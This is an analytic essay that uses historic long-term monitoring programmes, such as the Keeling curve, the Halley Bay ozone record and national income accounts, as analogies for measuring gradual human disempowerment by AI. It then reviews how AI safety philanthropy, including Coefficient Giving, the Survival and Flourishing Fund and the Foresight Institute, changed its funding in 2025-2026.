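An essay quoted by CO2.earth calls monitoring "science's Cinderella, unloved and poorly paid". Officials at the National Science Foundation (NSF), one of Keeling's main backers, told him they would not support "routine monitoring" indefinitely. Their objection was understandable, since the NSF's job was to fund new ideas and Keeling was adding measurements to an existing record. At one stage he was asked to separate the routine part of his work from the basic research so that another agency could pay for it, but he didn't reply.

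By the start of 1981 the NSF had decided to stop paying for the routine measurements. The Department of Energy took over the funding, but within months the new Reagan administration planned to end that too. The programme survived after Al Gore, then a congressman, held a hearing that embarrassed the administration. In 2013 Keeling's son Ralph, who had taken over the measurements, used Twitter to raise money from the public for salaries. *Opinion piece in The Economist on what is lost* (Monroe, 2025) reported that he was defending the record again in July 2025 because President Trump planned to cut the Mauna Loa Observatory. Congress has since limited the administration's cuts to climate science, according to the journalist Andrew Revkin.

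The sums were small throughout. AIP puts the annual amount at stake at barely $200,000. Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements* gives higher figures for Ralph Keeling's programme, about $700,000 a year until the NSF withdrew and about $350,000 afterwards. Even at $700,000 a year, the $22.7m that Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI in October 2026 would have funded the programme for 32 years, ignoring inflation. Enough money therefore existed in the world, but the record needed a modest sum every year from agencies that kept changing their priorities.

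The early start's effect on policy is hard to judge. The data showed that the oceans were not absorbing all of the carbon dioxide from industry, which made global warming a much more serious possibility. But governments did not sign a climate treaty until 1992, or agree on binding limits until the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Keeling thought many years might have passed before anyone else produced data as good as his. By the 1980s, though, scientists could measure past carbon dioxide in air bubbles trapped in Antarctic ice, so they could have reconstructed much of the record if nobody had kept it. Keeling's record, the best-known case for early monitoring, is therefore a weak example of data that would otherwise be lost.

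### Ozone at Halley Bay

Ozone leaves no comparable record in ice. The British Antarctic Survey began measuring it for the International Geophysical Year, mainly to improve weather forecasts and test theories about how air circulates. *Ozone hole* (2023), from the survey's parent body, the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), puts spending on ozone monitoring between 1957 and 2015 at £14.1m, or roughly £240,000 a year.

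In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Their argument should have made the Halley record more valuable, but scientists expected the largest losses above the tropics. Joseph Farman, who led the Halley work, thought the Antarctic spring was a poor season for detecting a trend because ozone varied so much then. One of his colleagues recalled in *Jon Shanklin* (Norton, 1999) that the team expected to wait 50 or 100 years for a significant change.

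The survey also lacked the staff to process its data. About ten years of readings had piled up on handwritten sheets when Shanklin joined in 1977 and began supervising their entry into a computer. For a public open day in 1983, he plotted recent ozone levels beside those of 20 years earlier, hoping to show that spray cans had done no harm, but the recent spring values looked lower.

Margaret Thatcher's government was meanwhile demanding savings from every agency. Farman's superiors had questioned whether the readings were useful, according to Bend Bulletin's *Farman discovered hole in ozone layer* (2013), and in the early 1980s the survey considered ending them because nothing seemed to be changing. Ending them a few years earlier would have cut off the record just as the ozone began to disappear.

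Farman, Shanklin and Brian Gardiner reported in a May 1985 paper that spring ozone over Halley had fallen by about 40% in a decade. Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It froze the production and use of ozone-destroying chemicals at 1986 levels and prepared for phasing them out, as MercoPress' *Forty years since the discovery of the ozone hole* (2025) recounts.

The consultancy Deloitte estimated for NERC that the discovery would otherwise have taken 5 to 10 years longer, and that the earlier treaty saved Britain £6.1bn to £11.2bn. That is at least 430 times what the monitoring cost. However, NERC had an interest in a high figure, and Deloitte (2021) acknowledged that it had lacked the time and resources to fully follow government guidance on such appraisals.

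The delay of 5 to 10 years is particularly doubtful. NASA was also measuring ozone by satellite. According to the climate science blog RealClimate, its scientists trusted their own low readings by December 1984 and were due to present them in August 1985. The Halley measurements may therefore have made the news public only three months sooner. At Deloitte's upper estimate of £1.3bn a year, a treaty three months earlier would have saved Britain about £325m, still 23 times the cost of the monitoring.

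Halley probably contributed more than three months, though. The satellite record covered only about half of the sun's 11-year cycle, and Shanklin recalled that some satellite researchers favoured a solar explanation. Halley had almost three decades of readings with the same technique, which made a solar cause much less plausible. Shanklin explained in an article for the United Nations that other Antarctic stations had only sporadic measurements.

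### Why the ozone record led to action sooner

Governments had already started work on the ozone problem. In March 1985, two months before the Halley paper, they adopted the Vienna Convention, which provided a framework for negotiating limits on CFCs but did not set any. The measurements had begun before a policy existed, but by the time the finding was published, diplomats had a framework in which to use it.

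The remedy was also relatively cheap. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and after some initial resistance they were willing to produce substitutes, so consumers could keep their refrigerators. Several countries, including the United States, had banned most CFC spray cans in the 1970s on theory alone, because alternatives were readily available. A government may not need monitoring to justify a precaution that costs little. The Halley data were most useful for justifying limits on the remaining uses of CFCs, which were harder to replace.

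Carbon dioxide, by contrast, came from nearly every power station, vehicle and factory. No company could offer a substitute for coal and oil at a similar price in 1960 or for decades afterwards. Any country that cut its emissions alone would bear the full cost and get a small share of the benefit.

Shanklin says in UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* that scientists could show politicians a picture of the ozone hole. The picture showed damage to a layer that protects people from skin cancer, which voters already feared. Keeling's curve, by contrast, showed the buildup of a harmless-looking gas, and people needed a climate model to connect the buildup to a drought or a flood.

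Monitoring became more useful once the treaty was in force. According to UKRI's *Meet the scientist who discovered the hole in the ozone layer*, when scientists noticed that CFCs were declining more slowly than they should, they traced the problem to a source in China, and the Chinese government acted. In 1970 the same measurement might have led only to another research paper, but under the treaty it was evidence of a violation that a particular government had to stop.

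### National income and a shrinking aquifer

Measurement can progress much faster when someone needs the result. In 1932, during the Great Depression, the US Congress was arguing about relief and public works without knowing how far the economy had shrunk. Officials had only fragmentary data, such as freight loadings and share prices. The Senate asked the Commerce Department to estimate national income, and the department borrowed the economist Simon Kuznets to lead the work. His report of January 1934, finished about a year after he started, showed that national income had fallen by about half between 1929 and 1932. During the Second World War, Kuznets and his colleagues used similar accounts to show that the military's production targets exceeded what the economy could produce.

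Kuznets came from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private institute that had been estimating national income since 1920 with money from philanthropic bodies such as the Carnegie Corporation. The Senate got its answer quickly because those grants had supported people who already knew how to calculate national income.

Monitoring the High Plains aquifer has had less effect. The aquifer lies beneath parts of eight American states and supplies a large share of the country's irrigation water. In 1984 Congress told the US Geological Survey to track its water levels, and farmers and officials have had good figures ever since. The water has still kept falling in much of Texas and western Kansas. A farmer who pumps less loses part of the harvest, while much of the water saved may go to neighbours who keep pumping.

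The freight company's directors were in much the same position. They knew what closing the depot would do to the town, and better data would not have saved it. Irrigators in part of Sheridan County, Kansas, are a hopeful exception. They agreed to a binding cut of about 20% in their pumping from 2013 and largely kept to it. They had meters on their wells, and the data helped once state law let them turn a local plan into an enforceable rule.

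### How far the analogies go

The well-known monitoring programmes are a biased sample, like the well-known successes of hits-based giving. Few people write about programmes that measured something for decades, found no change and then closed.

Suppose a funder paid for many programmes at £14.1m each, and the only benefit came from occasional successes as valuable as the ozone monitoring at Halley. At Deloitte's lower total of £6.1bn, one success in about 430 would cover the cost. If Halley advanced the treaty by only three months, the funder would need one in 23. These figures count only the benefits to Britain, so a funder concerned with the whole world could accept a lower success rate, but nobody knows the actual rate.

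The International Geophysical Year launched many series of measurements at about the same time, and most never became famous. As a start, a historian could list them, record how long each one lasted and what it cost, and check whether any government used the results. The sample would still include only physical measurements, but nobody would have chosen the cases for their success.

Human influence is also harder to define than a concentration of gas. The Scandinavian network failed to measure even carbon dioxide reliably, because its many stations were in unsuitable places. If a foundation had endowed those stations in 1955 for 50 years, it would have paid for a long series of readings that reflected local weather and farming. This is a reason for funders to fund work on methods before committing to a long series of measurements.

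National income is a closer comparison because it is also a quantity people had to invent. Economists had to decide whether to count unpaid housework and how to value government services, and Kuznets warned that the total was a poor measure of a nation's welfare. Governments adopted it anyway because they needed a figure. A measure of human influence could be useful despite similar faults, but politicians might pursue the figure and forget its limits, as many did with national income.

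AI may also leave much less time. Halley ran for 28 years before its great discovery, and companies could hand over a large part of their decisions in less than half of that. Rapid change is at least easier to detect. With one reading a year, a steady trend becomes clear after roughly

3.6 × (noise ÷ yearly change)^(2/3) years

where the noise is the typical random variation in a reading. The formula comes from fitting a straight line to the readings and waiting until its slope is twice the margin of error (one standard error).

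Suppose a survey of how often officials overrule AI advice has a noise of 2 percentage points. If the rate falls by half a point a year, the trend takes about 9 years to become clear, by which time the rate has dropped by 4.6 points. If it falls by 2 points a year, the trend is clear in under 4 years, but the rate has already dropped by 7.3 points. If the noise comes from surveying too few officials, surveying four times as many halves the noise and shortens the wait by 37%. A funder who expects rapid change should therefore pay for larger or more frequent surveys, rather than a cheap one designed to run for decades.

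### When early data paid off

The four cases suggest several conditions that help early data to influence decisions.

| Condition | Where it held | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what to measure | All four, though national income took years of argument | Not yet |
| The method stays the same for years | Carbon dioxide, ozone and the aquifer | Possible for surveys, but the AI systems in use change every few months |
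| Somebody can act on the finding | Ozone and national income; the aquifer in one Kansas county | Only in places, such as a company training its own assistant |
| The response is affordable | Ozone | Less likely as overruling AI becomes more expensive |
| The harm is easy to see | Ozone and national income | Unlikely while incomes are rising |

A small number of companies make the most capable AI systems, so governments could in principle address gradual disempowerment by regulating them, as they regulated the makers of CFCs to protect the ozone layer. But a refrigerator with a new coolant works about as well as an old one. AI, like fossil fuels or the aquifer, may be harder to replace, because a person doing an AI adviser's job may be slower and more expensive.

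These comparisons weaken the case for a large observatory that would track human influence for decades in the hope that someone eventually devises a policy. They support a smaller programme, closer to what the National Bureau of Economic Research did in the 1920s, in which a foundation pays a few economists and political scientists to work out definitions, test them in real organisations and publish some early estimates. If a crisis then led a legislature to ask how many public decisions officials still make themselves, somebody could answer within a year. Employing five researchers at $200,000 a year each would cost $10m over ten years.

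The programme would need protection from funding cuts like those Keeling faced. A foundation could commit all ten years of funding at the start, with a review halfway through to check whether the measures worked. It should also pay someone to look at the results every year, since a decade of Halley's readings stayed on paper while the ozone above the station thinned.

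## How philanthropic portfolios changed after January 2025

AI safety now attracts several times as much money as it did in January 2025, when *Gradual Disempowerment* came out, so a foundation willing to pay for ten years of measurement would have been easier to find in 2026. The growth also makes it harder to tell whether funders have changed their minds about structural risks. When a budget grows sixfold, most subjects receive more money, including those the funder values no more than before.

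### What would count as a shift

Coefficient Giving spent $168m on its main AI safety work in 2024 and is expected to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Suppose, with invented figures, that its spending on gradual disempowerment rose from $2m to $8m over the same period. The amount would have quadrupled while its share of the total fell from 1.2% to 0.8%.

The amount matters more to the researchers. Going from $2m to $8m is two doublings, which is a lot for a field of a few dozen people. But the share of the budget better shows whether the funder has become more hopeful about the problem. With logarithmic returns, the good done by the next dollar in a field is proportional to w ÷ x, where x is the money already going to the field and w is the importance of its problem multiplied by the fraction of the problem that doubling the money would solve. A funder gets the most from its budget when w ÷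 x is equal across all its fields, so it should divide its money in proportion to w. If it is the main funder of each field and its opinions don't change, the shares stay the same as the budget grows. The invented $2m should then have grown with the budget to about $12m. A rise to only $8m would suggest that the funder had become more doubtful or had found too few good applicants.

Existing grants can look new when a foundation relabels them. If it renewed a grant for research on automation and democracy under the heading "human empowerment," its records would show a new entry even though it was funding the same work.

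Timing can also be misleading evidence of the 2025 paper's influence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund created its Freedom and Fairness tracks in 2024, and the Future of Life Institute opened its call on power concentration the same year, so the paper inspired neither. Stronger evidence would be funding for the people who wrote it, or a call for proposals built around its argument.

### Coefficient Giving's larger budget

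Coefficient Giving committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024, and $351m in 2025. In March 2026, its chief executive warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. In September, it was on track to commit over $1 billion for the year, including $352m committed in August.

The clearest shift was towards technical research. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), technical safety grants rose from $46m in 2024 to $157m in 2025. If the annual totals above include all of these grants, the technical share rose from 27% to 45%, while funding for everything else grew by about 59%.

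Tractability was part of the reason for the change. By early 2025, Coefficient Giving had concluded that more capable models were making experimental safety research more tractable, and that the field was short of money and people rather than useful lines of research. This is unusually direct evidence that a belief about tractability can change how a large funder spends its money. But this belief concerned technical safety, and a funder could hold it without forming any view of structural risks.

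The largest grants follow the same pattern. Coefficient Giving approved $160m, its biggest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70m over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for work on controlling AI systems that may be deceptive. Another $10m, approved 12 days after the first conversation, will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Of the big grants the foundation has singled out, only the Epoch AI renewal is obviously connected to AI's effects on society, because part of it will pay for new programmes on the economics of AI.

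Smaller projects have fewer ways to get funding. In the public database for Coefficient Giving's main AI fund, Manifund counted 189 grants worth $324.3m for 2025 and 75 worth $240.6m for 2026 so far. The average grant rose from $1.7m to $3.2m, and the true increase is larger because the database omits the grants to Resolution and Redwood. The call for governance proposals, which would have suited theoretical work on gradual disempowerment, closed in January 2026. The two calls Manifund listed as open on 1 November were for building up the field and for running programmes and events.

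The newest funding route is Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders launched in September 2026. It seeks people to start organisations that deal with "critical, basic problems that no one owns", which fairly describes gradual disempowerment. The project's models are safety institutions in other industries, including aviation's incident investigators, medicine's trial regulators and finance's deposit insurance.

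Most of those institutions look for faults in particular products, but deposit insurance deals with a structural risk. In a bank run, each saver acts sensibly by withdrawing money before the others do, and together they ruin a bank that might have survived. A founder with a comparable idea for keeping people in charge of automated institutions might well interest Coefficient Giving. She would have to connect it to a catastrophe, since the foundation, according to Manifund, automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* also advertises for initiatives "aimed directly at" reducing such risks. The call's starting grants of $200,000 to $2m are too large for a historian who wants $50,000 to study Norway's oil institutions.

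Coefficient Giving also lost three long-serving specialists in big-picture AI strategy in 2025, including Tom Davidson, now at Forethought. They were among the staff best placed to assess ideas of this kind. Coefficient Giving was glad that outside organisations could host such researchers, but felt a growing need for people who could turn their work into plans for grants. It gave the example of a theoretical paper on using AI labour for safety, which it said was still a long way from such a plan. Kulveit and colleagues' paper is at least as far from a funding plan.

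### What the Freedom Track pays for

The Survival and Flourishing Fund appears at first sight to have moved decisively towards structural risks. The table shows what each group of recommenders contributed to its main round.

| Recommenders | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $11.78m (62%) | $14.97m (44%) | $13.49m (21%) |
| Freedom Track | $3.29m (17%) | $13.99m (41%) | $31.22m (49%) |
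| Fairness Track | $2.26m (12%) | $1.80m (5%) | $8.02m (13%) |
| Average of all recommenders | $1.69m (9%) | $3.58m (10%) | $10.40m (16%) |
| Total | $19.01m | $34.33m | $63.13m |

In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund still wanted its Freedom Track to counter concentrated authority and its Fairness Track to "empower the disempowered". It had expected each track to distribute $2m to $4m.

The tracks are groups of evaluators, however, and every eligible application goes to all of them. Each recommender specifies how valuable each additional dollar would be to each applicant, and the funders specify how valuable it would be to follow each recommender's advice. An algorithm then combines these valuations. A larger total for the Freedom Track can mean that the funders trusted its three recommenders with more money, or that those recommenders thought their favourite groups could use more,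 even if nobody had become more interested in freedom.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund set up the tracks partly because of politics. Its *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that the left and the right tend to champion different values, and that seeking consensus can neglect values that would benefit everyone. The fund therefore wanted strong supporters of each value among its evaluators. But someone who cares a great deal about freedom may still think the best use of money is to prevent a misaligned AI from killing everyone.

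This seems to have happened in 2025. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), recommenders crossed track boundaries so often that the distinctions became less meaningful. Applications flagged only for freedom received $1.11m, and those flagged for both values received $10.71m. More than half the money, $18.91m, went to applications flagged for neither. The eight largest recommendations covered a wide range of subjects:

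| Recipient | Total | From the Freedom Track | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $2.04m | $0.36m | Forecasts of advanced AI |
| AI Policy Institute | $1.64m | $0.58m | Polling and policy advocacy |
| MIRI | $1.61m | $1.56m | Misaligned superintelligence |
| SecureDNA | $1.50m | $0.08m | Screening of DNA orders |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1.31m | $0.03m | An online forum and a venue |
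| Palisade Research | $1.13m | $0.44m | Demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | $1.02m | $0.75m | Technology and security policy |
| PIBBSS | $1.01m | $1.00m | Research on intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems |

PIBBSS may support some work on how institutions behave, but none of the eight works mainly on people's loss of influence. The Freedom Track's largest contribution went to MIRI, whose central concern is AI takeover. Counting the whole 2026 Freedom total as money for structural risks would probably greatly overstate that funding.

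The growth between 2025 and 2026 came from a new donor, Dustin Moskovitz, who contributed $29.03m. Jaan Tallinn's contribution was almost unchanged, at $34.10m after $34.33m the year before. The earlier growth is also less impressive than it looks in the table, because the fund's total giving fell from $41m in 2024 to $35m in 2025, according to Manifund, even though its main round nearly doubled.

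### Money for the groups behind the literature

The best evidence of a real shift is a much smaller sum, the $706,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025 for the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS), which had led the work on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The fund had recommended $64,000 for the group the year before. The group's share of the round rose from 0.3% to 2.1%, so the increase was much larger than growth in the budget would explain.

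The $706,000 includes a $306,000 matching pledge, which ACS gets only if other donors contribute. At a one-to-one rate, ACS would have to raise $306,000 from them to collect the full pledge. The remaining $400,000 alone is 1.2% of the round, more than three times the 2024 share.

The whole increase in ACS's funding came from the Freedom Track, as the other recommenders' contributions fell from $52,000 to $17,000. It recommended $12,000 for ACS in 2024 and $689,000 in 2025, its fourth-largest recommendation that year. The track's total roughly quadrupled over the same period, but its recommendation for the AI Futures Project rose only from $352,000 to $361,000.

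The timing is consistent with the paper having attracted the money. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the track's three recommenders in 2025, had written about the paper at length and knew of no good solution to the problem. The announcement gives amounts by track, not by recommender, so it doesn't show whether he favoured the grant. If he did, he would be an example of an evaluator who thought the problem worth funding without knowing how to solve it.

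The increase may have other explanations. The fund chooses new recommenders every round, and the 2025 group might have liked ACS for different reasons. The money is for general support, and ACS also does alignment research that has little to do with disempowerment. Or ACS may just have asked for more. Still, ACS led a well-received paper and its funding rose elevenfold within months, which is about as strong as evidence in this field gets.

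Forethought gained much less from the round, with a recommendation of $103,000, far below the extra money it had sought at its launch. The Freedom Track contributed only $6,000 of that, although Forethought's researchers are among the best-known writers on extreme power concentration, the danger the track describes. Recommenders may have thought Forethought already had enough money, but the $6,000 is another reason not to infer a grant's subject from its track.

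ACS and Forethought together received 2.4% of the 2025 round. A broader count would add five organisations concerned with institutions or with technology's effects on society: the Center for Humane Technology ($468,000), the Effective Institutions Project ($378,000), the AI & Democracy Foundation ($195,000), the Meaning Alignment Institute ($149,000) and the Plurality Institute ($100,000). The total would then be $2.1m, or 6% of the round. Only some of that money will pay for work on gradual disempowerment, and most of these groups already had their own interests before the paper appeared.

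All of these sums are tiny by the standards of 2026. The grant to Resolution is more than 200 times the recommendation for ACS.

The history of MATS, an AI safety training programme, suggests that small sums can matter when a field is new. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to the student project that became MATS. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety. Coefficient Giving chose this example because it worked, so it does not show how often such grants succeed. But ACS's funding is already of the same order of magnitude as the grant that started MATS, and the field could still be much larger in 2032 despite its low share in 2025.

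### Funders that name gradual risks

A few newer funders explicitly include structural AI risks. In September 2026, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50m to the GTR AI Safety Fund, to be spent over three to seven years. Manifund lists the fund's interests as loss of control, cyber-security, weapons of mass destruction, power concentration, international agreements, and AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour. If the fund divided its money equally among the six, work on gradual effects would receive between €1.2m and €2.8m a year.

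That would be a large sum for the field, but the description covers more than gradual disempowerment. A study of whether chatbots make teenagers lonelier would fit it well, while one of why directors stop disagreeing with their AI systems might fit only if the fund counts boardroom behaviour as social behaviour. The grantees that GTR has named so far include Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and an organisation for whistleblowers.

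The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026, includes "post-AGI governance" among its main interests. The phrase covers how societies should run themselves once AI can do most human work, which is very close to the question Raymond Douglas was trying to answer. The fund's typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000 would suit many of the projects on his list. But the fund started with only about $0.9m, has one full-time employee, and must divide its money between governance, technical research, forecasting and training.

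Manifund estimates these two funds at about $14 million combined for 2026. Its estimates for all 13 funders it profiles total roughly $1.85 billion, which counts some money twice because funders give to one another. So the funds that name gradual or post-AGI problems control less than 1% of the money, and they spend some of that on other things.

The call closest to Kulveit and colleagues' argument is from the Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies. In the "Human Empowerment" part of its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, which closed on 31 October 2026, Foresight asks when people should keep control of a decision and when they should leave it to AI. It considers control worth keeping if it improves results, if it is right in itself even if it has drawbacks, or if people could never get it back. It warns that by conceding the wrong decisions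 "we lose the capacity to steer our own future".

Foresight also worries about the opposite mistake, insisting on human control that adds nothing. This can waste the benefits of AI and produce "oversight theatre", in which people only appear to be in charge. Foresight therefore wants evidence about when oversight helps, and ways to detect and repair hollow oversight. A survey of how often officials overrule AI advice could qualify under both headings.

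These projects could show the freight company's directors that the depot is one of the decisions they should keep, but wouldn't cover the 6 pence. Foresight's grants are typically $30,000 to $100,000, and it says human empowerment projects like these will get less than most. Applicants need milestones they can reach within one to three years, and Foresight prefers people willing to work in person at its offices in San Francisco or Berlin.

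The OpenAI Foundation could spend far more. It treats the economic effects of AI as part of its work on AI resilience, but is developing a separate programme on them "given the scale of the economic transition". In June it said it was finalising resilience grants worth over $130m, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them. An economic programme might fund research on wages, taxes or retraining, and could easily miss that people were losing influence if their incomes were rising.

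The foundation also has a conflict of interest, because much of its wealth is a stake in OpenAI, whose value depends partly on how much work its systems take over. When Coefficient Giving invests in AI and biosecurity companies, it now donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, to avoid a similar conflict between those companies' profits and its grants on AI policy.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $2m to $4m in 2026 for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", an unusual response to disempowerment. It hopes that technologies for improving human intelligence will let people keep pace with AI economically. In principle this addresses the cause that Kulveit and colleagues emphasise, since employers would still need workers who were as good as the machines. But a technology that takes years to develop and test would have to catch up with AI systems that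 improve every few months. Greater intelligence also wouldn't remove the financial pressure to close the depot, since cleverer directors would still have lost 6 pence by keeping it open.

### Very small grants

The funding gap for small projects has narrowed. In 2025 many of Douglas's projects were too small for a foundation to assess. By November 2026 BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,181 "rapid grants" averaging about $3,000, and it decides in five days on average. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people a combined budget of around $20m to make fast grants, up from $4m when the programme began.

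These schemes remove one practical obstacle to work on gradual disempowerment but do not favour it. Whoever reviews an application still decides whether, for example, a history of Norway's oil money counts as AI safety.

Having more evaluators does not always widen the range of subjects funded. Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in 2026 on which donors share evaluators and split the cost of grants, expected to distribute about $45m in its first round. One of its grantmakers writes in *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* that they will fund only work that might delay or avert an unaligned superintelligence, which they think would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe. They put the combined existential risk from engineered diseases, autonomous weapons, mass unemployment and cyber-attacks in the low tens of per cent.

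This grantmaker mostly gives less than $50,000 at a time and has only a small part of the platform's money, but the essay is still a useful example of a refusal unrelated to tractability. Someone with these beliefs would turn down a cheap, well-designed study of human influence because another danger seemed far more serious.

### Concentrated power attracts more support

Power concentration has gained more than gradual disempowerment. In June 2025, 80,000 Hours revised its ranking of global problems, putting AI-enabled power grabs near the top and gradual disempowerment on a list of emerging, more speculative challenges (*Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*). Because power grabs were neglected, it thought they might be even more important for people to consider working on than AI takeover.

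80,000 Hours advises people on careers and does not make grants, but several funders' calls have a similar emphasis.

| Funder | Concentrated power | Gradual loss of influence | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 | The stated concern of the Freedom Track | Partly covered by the Fairness Track | $31.22m and $8.02m, much of it possibly for other subjects |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Named | Gradual effects on development and behaviour | €50m over three to seven years for six subjects |
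| Foresight Institute, 2026 | A theme of the whole call | "Human Empowerment" | Usually up to $100,000 a grant, and less for empowerment |
| Transformative AI Fund | Could fall under governance | Could fall under post-AGI governance | About $0.9m to start with, for all subjects |

The difference is clearest at the Foresight Institute. In the introduction to *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* (2026), the institute warns that AI may centralise computing power, talent and decisions. The whole programme is meant to counter that. Human empowerment is one area of the programme and has smaller grants.

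Funders also favor work on the related problem of how countries other than the United States and China can keep some say over AI. In 2026, the Astralis Foundation's call *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, run with Macroscopic Ventures, offered about $10m for this work, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2m. The call identifies who could act and what they could use, such as a country's place in the chip supply chain or its ability to host neutral inspectors. But a country could keep its say in international negotiations while its own ministers left more and more decisions to AI, so spreading power among governments would not necessarily preserve their citizens' influence.

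This pattern fits the idea that funders want a clear first step. In a call on power concentration, they can request proposals for audits, whistleblower protection or a treaty, each of which has an obvious user. The pattern also fits the simpler explanation that funders find coups and monopolies more frightening or more likely than a slow drift.

Not every funder has become more interested in concentrated power. The Future of Life Institute, which offered up to $4m for work on the subject in 2024, had no comparable call open in November 2026. Its published grants for 2025 total $7.08m, the largest being $2.3m for the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. Its one open programme pays people who make videos and other media about AI, and gives priority to work on the industry's "race-to-replace", harms from advanced systems and loss of control.

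### Wealth, timelines and jobs

New wealth accounts for most of the growth in the amounts given. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving reported that Good Ventures was eager to give faster and that the AI boom seemed likely to create many new donors. By September, Coefficient Giving was enlarging the field so that organisations would be ready to use the new donors' money. But wealth alone would leave the shares of funding roughly constant, so it does not explain the move towards technical research or ACS's larger share of the 2025 round.

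Funding could also disappear if AI companies lose much of their value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied up in AI, and asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter passed on an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's Claude but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that funding might matter less after such a crash, since AI progress would probably slow. Slower progress would partly offset the loss of funding for research on AI takeover, but it would do very little for a ten-year series of measurements, because a gap in the record would be permanent.

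Shorter timelines probably did more to change the shares. Coefficient Giving's first reason for moving faster is that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. If a hostile superintelligence might arrive in 2029, a harm that builds up over decades seems like a problem for later. The Foresight Institute's demand for results within one to three years also puts slow projects at a disadvantage, even in a call that welcomes the subject.

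A faster transition would also bring gradual disempowerment forward. If AI can do most office work by 2030, companies and ministries could hand over decisions within a few years, leaving less time to measure human influence before it changed. Short timelines are therefore a good reason to drop a 30-year observatory, but not to stop funding work on gradual disempowerment. Coefficient Giving says it is spreading its bets and has no single theory of how to make AI go well.

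Worries about jobs are a more likely cause of the new economic programmes than the literature on disempowerment. The OpenAI Foundation refers to the scale of the economic transition, and the Future of Life Institute's media programme has put the replacement of workers first. People can worry about unemployment without having read Kulveit and colleagues, and a programme that starts from lost wages does not have to consider what happens to courts, elections or company boards.

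The paper's influence is therefore most plausible where the sums are small. ACS's funding rose sharply soon after publication, and the Foresight Institute's description of human empowerment closely resembles the paper's argument without mentioning the paper. The first list of projects funded under that heading will be more informative than the call. Foresight expects to take about three months to decide, so its decisions should come in early 2027.
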